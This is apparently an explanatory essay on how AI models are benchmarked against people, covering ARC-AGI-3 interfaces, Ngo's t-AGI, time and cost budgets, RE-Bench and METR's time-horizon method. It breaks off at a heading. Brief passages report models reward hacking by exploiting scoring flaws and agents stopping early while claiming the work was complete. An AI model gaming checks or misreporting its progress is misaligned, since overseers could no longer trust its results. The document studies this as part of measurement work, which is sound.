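ARC-AGI-3 allows the same kind of check on a model's interface. GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on this benchmark, which consists of 135 small computer games. The games come without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which designed the benchmark, tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco.

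The foundation matched many of the conditions for people and models. Both got the same prompt and list of available moves, and neither was told that this was an ARC test, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. People had one attempt at each game and received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. The foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games and abandoned the hard ones, apparently because they had misunderstood the bonus.

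A model's score depends on how many moves it needs. For each level of a game it is

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the model's number of moves and h is the median number among people who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many moves as the median gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Levels completed in fewer moves than the median earn a small bonus, and unfinished levels score zero. The total is an average over the games in which later levels count for more, so 62.7% is neither the share of games solved nor a percentile.

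The baseline is stricter than "the median person" suggests, because it leaves out everyone who failed. Suppose ten people try a level and four of them finish, in 20, 30, 40 and 50 moves. The foundation uses the higher of the two middle values, 40. A model that also needs 40 moves only matches the baseline, even though it did better than seven of the ten people.

ARC Prize also says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning at least two people solved each one. On the 25 public games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. On one of these games, 12 of the 14 people who tried it failed. The foundation revised or dropped games that were too hard for people, so the 100% is a panel's pooled score on games chosen because its members could solve them.

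### Which of Astra's scores is fair

The foundation's standard interface lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. A second interface also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results of both on 55 games that are not public:

| Reasoning effort | Standard interface | Reasoning preserved |
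|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. With effort held constant, changing the interface changed the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort. The interface mattered more than effort, since Astra scored higher with the second interface and no reasoning effort than with the standard interface at maximum effort.

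OpenAI had already reported a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). The standard interface at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, and the oldest moves once the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. The interface therefore accounted for about 25 points of the 35-point gap between Sol and the average tester, and the remaining 10 points may reflect a real difference in ability.

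Even Astra's lower score, 62.7%, is above OpenAI's 48% estimate for the average tester, and it comes from games that are harder than the public ones. If the estimate is about right, Astra beats the average tester with either interface. The choice of interface affects only whether Astra also reaches the stricter baseline set by people who finished each level.

The standard interface has the advantage of treating every company's models alike. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. And it has reason to distrust special interfaces, which can contain their designers' own solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that with an interface built by researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but scored 0% on another game with or without that interface.

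That is a good reason to reject interfaces written for these games, but the interface that raised Astra's score wasn't written for them. It uses features that OpenAI offers to any developer, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes.

The higher score is the fairer one to compare with people's scores, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. To match the standard interface for models, the foundation would have had to make the testers forget everything except their notes after each move, and few people would accept the result as a measure of how well humans learn new games.

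Burnell and colleagues see a problem with crediting a model for what its surrounding software does, which they compare to concluding that people become more intelligent when given a calculator. Preserving a train of thought is more like ordinary memory than like a calculator, so the comparison applies better to another test, in which Astra could run its own code and wrote a program to solve mazes. The human testers had no such tools, and ARC Prize treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

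A comparison between models works better when both use the same interface, such as the standard one. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard interface. TNW, which had made the same mistake, gives the scores on the standard interface as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

The claim that Astra has reached "human parity", which OpenAI quoted when it released the model, is based on how many moves it needs to solve a level. With its reasoning preserved and at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence that it needs less trial and error than people who solve the same levels.

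The conditions still differed, and the difference favored Astra on this measure. People earned their bonus for finishing a game, however many moves they made, and the testers asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes. Trying a move was often quicker than working out what it would do. Astra could reason at length before each move without hurting its score. Running it on the 55 games at maximum effort cost about $17,300, or $315 per game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they solved it.

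## Comparing people and models on a fixed time budget

In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a definition of human-level AI with the time limit built in. A system is a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t to do the task. AGI then becomes a scale instead of a single threshold. These are some of his examples:

| Time t | Tasks on which the system must beat most experts |
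|---|---|
| One second | Recognizing objects in images, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| One minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
| One hour | Exams, diagnosing patients, most tasks in white-collar jobs |
| One day | Writing insightful essays, negotiating business deals, running experiments |
| One month | Founding a startup, supervising large projects, writing an operating system |
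| One year | Basically everything |

Ngo chose experts as the comparison group because most people have hardly any experience with most tasks, and beating "most humans" at programming means little when most humans can't program. He judged the systems of 2023 to be one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

Ngo compared what people can do in a limited time with what an AI can do in any amount of time, and he set aside how many copies of the AI run. He expected that a system able to do a task would nearly always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. Giving both sides eight hours is therefore a stricter test of the model than his definition requires.

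Ngo also extended the scale to groups. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t, and he usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that beats all eight billion people working together for a year. Nobody could run that test, but smaller values of n describe ordinary teams.

One reader objected that the time budget leaves out preparation, since an expert's one-second answer may rest on years of thought. The reader had helped design an unusual lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser, and could immediately list the effects of a design change, but only after a month or two of puzzling over the device. Ngo replied that the month of research was the real task, so the fair comparison was with a one-month AGI. He added that it would be unfair to quiz an AI on exactly the questions one expert had been studying. His answer preserves the definition, but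 testers then have to know how much preparation went into the expert's answer before they choose t.

### Whether long projects split into short ones

Ngo noted that some projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, take people much longer than a year. He still thought a one-year AGI would beat people at nearly everything, because people can almost always divide such projects into subtasks that don't require knowledge of the whole.

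That example supports him only in part. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, so Andrew Wiles could work on the conjecture without redoing Ribet's part. But Wiles then needed about seven years, and he could hardly have divided the work into seven one-year assignments, because he didn't know at the start which methods would succeed. Dividing a project well can be the hardest part of it, and a system can be bad at this and still qualify as a one-year AGI, since it has to outperform people only on most tasks.

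Errors also compound. If a project has ten parts and a system has a 90% chance of completing each, it completes all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If something detects each failure and the system can try again once, its chance of completing each part rises to 99%, and its chance of completing the project rises to 90%. The argument from splitting therefore depends on whether someone can check the parts.

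Workers who take over one part of a project also lose what their predecessors learned. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared AI agents that kept their state from earlier research tasks with agents that started each task from scratch, usually with 30 minutes per task. The agents that kept their state found good solutions sooner, but the others often caught up near the deadline. At least on tasks this short, losing context slowed agents more than it worsened their final solutions.

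Ngo's premise is more plausible for a year than for a day. Christiano proposed building long projects out of one-day pieces, but nobody can learn calculus and then general relativity in a day. In a year, a capable person can learn a large part of a new field. Testing the claim directly would require many experts to each spend a year on the same tasks as the model, and the results still wouldn't show what happens on projects that take ten years.

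### Equal time, equal labor and equal cost

A tester who wants to limit both people and models must choose whether to equalize clock time, labor, or cost. Equal clock time means that both have the same deadline. Equal labor means that both have the same total working hours, so two copies of a model that run for four hours use eight hours. Equal cost means that both can spend the same amount of money.

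In an invented example, an engineer who charges $100 an hour spends eight hours making a program faster and scores 70 points. A copy of a model costs $25 an hour. In eight hours one copy scores 60, the best of four copies scores 68, and the best of ten scores 75.

| What is equal | Engineer | Model | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time (8 hours) | 70 | 75 (ten copies) | Model |
| Labor (8 working hours) | 70 | 60 (one copy) | Engineer |
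| Cost ($800) | 70 | 68 (four copies) | Engineer |

If the model's price fell to $10 an hour, $800 would pay for ten copies, and the model would also win on cost without becoming any more capable.

The price of running AI agents varies widely. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. An attempt by GPT-6 Astra cost $235 on average, or roughly $25 per hour of work, while one by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $1.37, or roughly 25 cents per hour. Astra scored 44% and DeepSeek 12%. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. An equal-cost comparison would set those agents against about 29 engineers at $800 a day.

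Comparing equal hours of labor makes sense between people but is hard to interpret for machines, because the same model does the same work in half the hours on chips that are twice as fast. Clock time matters most in an emergency, and an employer with no urgent deadline will care most about cost.

*Buildrix* (2026), a pilot study in building engineering, shows how much the result can depend on the budget. Across eight tasks, engineers scored 84 on average and AI agents scored 78. The engineers succeeded every time and the agents in 79% of runs. But the engineers reported spending between 8 and 160 hours on each task, while an agent's run took nine minutes on average and cost between $0.20 and $1.22, depending on the task. The engineers would have had almost nothing to submit after nine minutes, but they win on quality if the deadline is a month. If the budgets were equal in money instead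 of time, one $800 day of an engineer's work would pay for more than 600 runs, and the result would depend on whether anyone could pick out the best one.

### RE-Bench and the human lead at longer budgets

In 2024 METR published RE-Bench, which compared human experts with models at several time budgets on seven research-engineering tasks in machine learning. Participants try to improve a score rather than find an answer, so more time is nearly always useful. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the experts had a fixed limit of eight hours and were told to score as high as they could. They also had access to AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

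The best models of 2024 scored higher than the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored higher with longer budgets. "AI beats experts at AI research" and "experts beat AI at AI research" were therefore both accurate summaries of the experiment, depending on the time budget.

The same pattern appeared in *PaperBench* (2025), where people and OpenAI's model o1 tried to replicate the results of AI research papers. The model was ahead at first, but people overtook it after 24 hours. Human scores rose slowly in the early hours, perhaps because people were still absorbing the paper. The hours were not quite equivalent, though. The participants worked part-time over four weeks and recorded their hours on timesheets, while o1 ran for 36 hours. The participants therefore also had time between work sessions to think about the problem, which their timesheets did not include.

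The experts' lead at eight hours on RE-Bench has probably disappeared. METR later counted a run as a pass if it reached the average score of experts who had spent between seven and nine hours on the task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, drawing on METR's records, lists success rates of 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. If these rates use the same threshold, as seems likely, Opus 4.6 nearly always did at least as well as the average expert with a full working day. Anthropic has since released much stronger models. The RE-Bench result would still not make Opus 4.6 an eight-hour AGI, because seven tasks in one field are a tiny part of "most cognitive tasks".

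Newer benchmarks allow models more time but often don't give people the same time limit. Xuan (2026), in *REE*, gave four AI agents up to 12 hours to improve a working solution to each of 100 research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%, and on average both did so within the first two hours. The expert solutions came from the scientific literature, and their inventors may have spent months on them. In that respect, beating one in two hours is more impressive than beating an expert who also had two hours. But the agents mostly adapted or combined methods already known in the field, and a specialist with 12 hours and the same starting point might have improved on the established solution too.

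Results on other research tasks are lower. Udinmwen reports, from OpenAI's figures, that the company's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports that the best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score on 45 AI research tasks. The best possible score can be something like 100% accuracy, which human researchers might not come near either, so this doesn't mean Astra is at 30% of human level. The title of METR's November 2026 update begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and continues that they are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

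### How models use a deadline

The time limit also changes how the models rank. Cole and colleagues ran six of their models at limits from 1/128 of each task's full time upward. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. Fable drew level at a quarter and was 10 points ahead at the full limit. On an eight-hour task, Astra is therefore better at one hour and Fable at eight. An expert who scored between them at both limits would beat only Fable at one hour and only Astra at eight.

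A time limit can change which kind of work an agent does best. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write new tasks for other models, based on tasks from three existing collections. When the time limit rose from 45 minutes to three hours, Kimi K3's score rose from 0.18 to 0.54. It did best with the AutomationBench collection at 45 minutes and with Terminal-Bench-Science at three hours.

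A deadline can affect a model's work even if the model finishes early. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had four hours in some runs and eight in others, and changed nothing else. On a task of designing an electric aircraft, it scored 14 points higher with the eight-hour limit, although 38 of those 48 runs finished within four hours. With the four-hour limit, it often stopped after about an hour. Opus evidently planned its work around the stated limit. People pace themselves too, so a fair comparison should give people and models the same deadline in advance, instead of letting people work for eight hours and using their scores from the two-hour mark.

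Many agents leave most of their time unused. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 665 runs by seven models on research-engineering tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs the agent stopped by itself, typically after about a third of the allotted time. Most of these agents reported that the work was complete, and only a tenth of all runs included any check of the clock. Further improvement was still possible, since other runs of the same model on the same task, with similar scores when the agent stopped, gained another 4.8 points on average by the deadline.

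The same behavior appears on much longer projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an agent that tried six approaches to a research problem and ruled them all out within 14 hours. It did not look for a seventh, although it had 110 hours left. The study attributes this to models learning from human writing how long work takes, and not recognizing how much more they can do in an hour than a person can.

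These early stops complicate scoring. Zheng and colleagues found that the two models that stopped earliest ranked last on gains per hour allowed, but first and second on gains per hour worked. The first measure reflects what an employer gets after handing over a task and returning at the deadline. A researcher who wants to know the most a model can do should look for ways to keep it working, which is a matter of elicitation. According to the leaderboard of another benchmark, PostTrainBench, its operators manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped early. Few testers would do the same for a human expert who left early, but they usually pay the expert to stay.

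### Sixteen short attempts or one long one

An eight-hour budget can also pay for sixteen attempts of half an hour. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of solving the problem, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

or 81%. A single eight-hour attempt would have to succeed more than 81% of the time to be the better choice.

The calculation assumes that the tester has a way to recognize a correct solution. Without one, a tester who submits one of the sixteen attempts at random still has a 10% chance of success. An imperfect check gives a result in between. Suppose a test accepts every correct solution but also accepts 10% of the wrong ones, and the tester submits a random solution from those that pass. At least one solution passes 97% of the time, but only 53% of the solutions that pass are correct, so the overall chance of success is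 about 51%. Extra attempts also don't help if the model fails on the same problems every time.

Cole and colleagues note that the best way to split the time budget in RE-Bench depended on the agent. Some agents did best with many half-hour attempts and others with fewer two-hour attempts. A model's "eight-hour score" could therefore be the best of sixteen half-hour attempts, compared with one person's eight hours of continuous work.

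Cole and colleagues directly compared one run at the full time limit with two runs at half of it, using two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on five tasks. From each pair of half-length runs, they submitted the one that scored better on practice cases the agent could see. They then graded all submissions on hidden cases. The single full-length run scored 5.7 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 7.2). One half-length run scored 9.7 points less than a full-length run, and choosing the better of two by practice score recovered only 4.0 of those points. Even if they had always chosen the run that did better on the hidden cases, the half-length runs would have scored 3.4 points less than the full-length run.

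Across 21 tasks, Cole and colleagues picked one of eight attempts by its score on the practice cases. In physical engineering, this achieved 71% of the possible gain from a random attempt to the best one. In software engineering it achieved 34%, partly because one attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden ones. Repeated attempts are therefore most useful where a reliable test already exists.

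Zheng and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion by replaying recorded runs. Starting a fresh attempt after an agent had quit raised the score by 4.4 points, because it used time that would otherwise have been left unused. Interrupting an agent that was still working to give its remaining time to a fresh attempt lowered the score by 5.8 points. The models in both studies were still making progress late in their runs, so cutting a run short lost more than a second attempt gained.

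### People with different models on the same task

In most research jobs in 2026, the choice is between people using different models more than between a person and a model. Measuring how much AI helps has become difficult because few people will now work without it. METR found that AI tools made experienced software developers about 20% slower in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that when METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do some tasks without AI. Those who refused are probably the ones AI helps most, which would make the estimate of its benefit too low. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it unclear how long they had spent on each task.

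METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on November 30, 2026, avoids the first problem by giving every participant an AI model. Participants all had the same task, making a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and eight hours of active human time to do it. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, a 1.8x speedup.

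This design turns a difference in quality into a difference in time, which is easier to interpret than points on a benchmark. But the size of the speedup depends on how quickly progress slows down. Suppose that people with the older model cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 32 in the first half of the day, and only to 30 by the end. A newer model that gets them to 30 minutes in 4.4 hours has the same speedup of 1.8, although the script is barely two minutes faster than the older model's at that point. If progress had been steady all day, a speedup of 1.8 would mean a much larger difference in the result.

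The measured speedup also depends on which hours are counted. *PaperBench* included the hours when a participant's machine ran experiments overnight, whereas METR's pilot counted active human hours. A model that can work alone for long stretches reduces the time its user spends on a task, even if the task takes just as long to finish. The speedup of 1.8 therefore measures human labor saved on one task, compared with an older model. Project completion times would improve less at a company whose researchers spend most of the day waiting for experiments to finish.

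## How METR's time horizon turns human time into a scale

In a test with a fixed time budget, everyone stops after the same amount of time, and the tester compares what they have produced. For its best-known measure, METR instead lets people work until they finish a task and uses the time they take as the task's length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If a model completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours, its horizon is two hours.

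*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure in 2025, credits Ngo with the idea of using human time to put AI abilities in context. Ngo's t-AGI has to do better work than most experts who have time t, whereas a model in METR's tests only has to pass. METR wanted a single scale for models released years apart. GPT-2, from 2019, would score about zero on a benchmark hard enough to challenge a 2025 model, and every recent model would get full marks on one easy enough for GPT-2. GPT-2's horizon is two seconds of human time, and that of OpenAI's o3, from 2025, is about 110 minutes.

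### Choosing the tasks

To cover that range, METR combined three collections of tasks. It enlarged the set in January 2026 and called the result version 1.1.

| Collection | Tasks in version 1 | Tasks in version 1.1 | Human time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (single steps of software work) | 66 | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds |
| HCAST (varied software tasks) | 97 | 157 | 1 minute to 30 hours |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research engineering) | 7 | 5 | 8 hours |
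| Total | 170 | 228 | |

One of the shortest tasks, picking out the shell script from four files, takes people three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

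Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. A person would need 1,000 hours to solve 1,000 one-hour math problems, but 1,000 people could each solve one. METR's results and FAQ page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, therefore counts them as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The coherence rule excludes the projects that are easiest to split, so a model can't reach a long time horizon by doing many short jobs in a row.

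The tasks must also be self-contained, have clear instructions, and be scorable by a program. METR keeps about 85% of the tasks in version 1.1 private, which makes it less likely that a model was trained on them.

### Timing the baseliners

METR's baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. They start each task unfamiliar with the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors rather than to established employees.

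For version 1, METR used just over 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts on the single-step tasks, but in only 286 of 558 (51%) on the longer tasks in the other two collections. A model that passes half of these longer tasks therefore isn't necessarily less reliable than the people METR hired.

METR sets aside the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people finish a task in 1, 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 16, or about 2.5 hours, while the ordinary average is 3.7 hours. One very slow person therefore affects the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. The geometric mean also treats taking twice as long and taking half as long as equal deviations, which suits a scale on which progress is measured in doublings.

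People's times vary widely on the same task. METR estimates, from tasks that several people completed, that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For a two-hour task, most attempts would therefore take between about 40 minutes and six hours. Averaging four successful attempts would reduce the factor to about 1.7.

Discarding failures also affects the labels, because the human time then describes only people who finished, as in the baseline for ARC-AGI-3. If the weaker half of a group gives up on a task, the group as a whole would have needed longer than the labeled time. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, finds that taking failed attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

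Some tasks have no completion time from a human, because nobody attempted them or everybody failed. For these, a researcher estimates how long the task would take, sometimes after consulting an expert. METR did this for 21 tasks in version 1. The estimates are less accurate than measured times, and 80% of them are within a factor of about four of the true length.

METR relies on estimates most for its longest tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that version 1.1 of the task set has 31 that take humans eight hours or more, and that METR measured human times for only five of them. The other 26 make up about 11% of the set, but they heavily influence METR's measurements of the strongest models. Cost is an obvious obstacle to timing more of them. If half of all attempts fail and the failures last as long as the successes, timing three successful attempts at a 40-hour task takes six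 people and 240 hours of skilled work.

RE-Bench is an exception. Because its experts worked to a fixed limit, METR labels every RE-Bench task as eight hours long.

### Running the models

A model can't edit files or run programs by itself, so METR connects it to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and returns the results. METR's main elicitation step is to choose and adjust the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks. The model then makes several independent attempts at each task in the main set, within limits on time and the amount of text it can process. METR used eight attempts per task in the 2025 paper, and its later description of the procedure gives six.

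METR counts every attempt as either a pass or a failure. Many tasks have only two possible results, but others give a score. For those, METR sets a threshold meant to represent human performance. On HCAST, this threshold is the target score that the baseliners also had to reach.

Some models pass tasks by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for this with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review suspicious attempts before deciding whether to change the result. METR also checks whether the model had enough resources to do the task. Evaluating one model typically takes at least one to two weeks, although the attempts would take only about a day if nothing broke.

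Many tasks belong to families of up to 20 similar tasks, and a model that can do one of them can often do the rest. To stop large families from dominating the result, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of ¼, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time and a success rate for every task. It assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

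P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon and β (beta) sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, then t/h is 1 and the chance of success is ½, whatever the value of β. Plotted against the logarithm of t, the chance of success follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from near 100% for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones. A computer fits h and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make that model's actual passes and failures most probable.

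Psychologists fit similar curves to exam results using item response theory, which usually infers the difficulty of each question from the answers people give. METR instead bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people, so it assumes that each doubling of that time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian found that this assumption fails for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, longer tasks are hardly any harder for models on average.

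Once the curve is in place, it gives a horizon for any success rate, not only 50%. Solving the formula for t gives the length at which the predicted chance of success is p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. This means that each time a task's length doubles, the logarithm of the odds of success falls by 0.6, so the odds shrink to about 55% of what they were. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the slope per doubling has to be divided by ln 2, or 0.693, which gives β ≈ 0.87. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and the horizon is 10 × 0.25^(1/0.87), or about 2 hours. Other success rates give:

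| Success rate p | 1/p − 1 | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 50 hours |
| 50% | 1 | 10 hours |
| 80% | 0.25 | 2 hours |
| 90% | 0.11 | 47 minutes |
| 95% | 0.053 | 20 minutes |
| 99% | 0.010 | 3 minutes |

An employer who can check the work and throw away the failures might give this model a 10-hour task, but one who needs it to be right 99 times in 100 would have to stick to three-minute tasks, which are 1/200 as long.

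The three-minute figure is an extrapolation and could be badly wrong. The curve's shape comes mostly from tasks that the model sometimes completes and sometimes fails, and the formula extends that shape to tasks the model almost never fails. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in a set of 50 has a faulty scoring program that fails every answer, even a perfect model scores 98%. The 20% horizon in the table is also an extrapolation, since no task in version 1.1 takes longer than 30 hours.

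A small change in slope has a large effect on the horizon at high success rates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes. These figures imply a slope of about 0.4 per doubling, which gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds under the formula. Opus's horizon is longer than the invented model's at 50% but shorter at 80% and much shorter at 99%, so which model is more capable depends on the success rate required.

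METR estimates the uncertainty in a horizon by randomly resampling task families, tasks and attempts thousands of times and refitting the curve each time. The intervals are wide. In version 1.1, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Much of this error is common to all models, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon. METR is therefore more confident about how fast horizons grow than about the horizon of any one model.

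### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon describes how hard tasks are by how long they take people. It is often misread as meaning that a model can work alone for two hours. When AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they write code quickly and often get it right the first time, and partly because they have less to look up. The horizon also doesn't limit how long an agent can keep running, and an agent could work on a task for days and still fail.

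A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, when its horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the mixed third. A user who learned to recognize the tasks GPT-5 always completes could rely on it for those, even though they are longer than its 80% horizon.

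The tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon does not measure performance on all work of that length. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If the range were a factor of 1,000, a model with a 10-hour horizon in one field could have a 36-second horizon in another.

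Even within software, an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can take over an employee's working day. The eight hours come from baseliners who, unlike the employee, didn't know the project. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on work from its own employees than on the tasks in METR's original set (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

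Long horizons are also easy to misread because they count working time, not calendar time. METR treats a month as about 167 hours of work, and a working week is about 40 hours. A model with a 24-hour horizon can therefore do half of the tasks that take someone three working days.

### The seven-month doubling

In 2025, METR plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). At that rate, it grows about 3.4-fold a year. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

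To see what had improved, METR's researchers read a sample of failed attempts by two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and the later o1:

| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up or stopping too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4 often got stuck in a loop, while o1 could usually try something else. There are more chances to make mistakes in long tasks, so better recovery alone could lengthen the horizon considerably. Because o1 solved more tasks than GPT-4, the ones it failed were harder, so the rise in early stopping doesn't show that it was worse in that respect.

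### Version 1.1 and the end of the scale

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because some descriptions were confusing, some tasks were easy to cheat on, or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to different software, which had a relatively small effect. The new tasks changed the horizons of models that had themselves not changed:

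| Model | Horizon in version 1 | Horizon in version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The older models went down and the newer ones went up, which made recent growth look steeper. The estimated doubling time also depends on the year in which the trend line begins:

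| Models released since | Doubling time in version 1 | Doubling time in version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the version 1.1 figure for 2019 onward uses their old horizons. In both versions, doubling times are shorter for later periods, which is good evidence that growth had accelerated. How much it accelerated is less certain, because the change of tasks alone shortened the doubling time for models since 2023 by more than a month, and METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

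On March 3, METR also corrected an error in its curve-fitting program, which had penalized steep slopes and so made every curve a little too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

By then the models were reaching the end of the scale. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reported that the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because few tasks were long enough for the model to fail. When a model passes nearly every task, its horizon is clearly long but hard to estimate precisely. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that the tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken human contractors eight hours or less. In May, METR added a warning to its results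 page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### The November 2026 update

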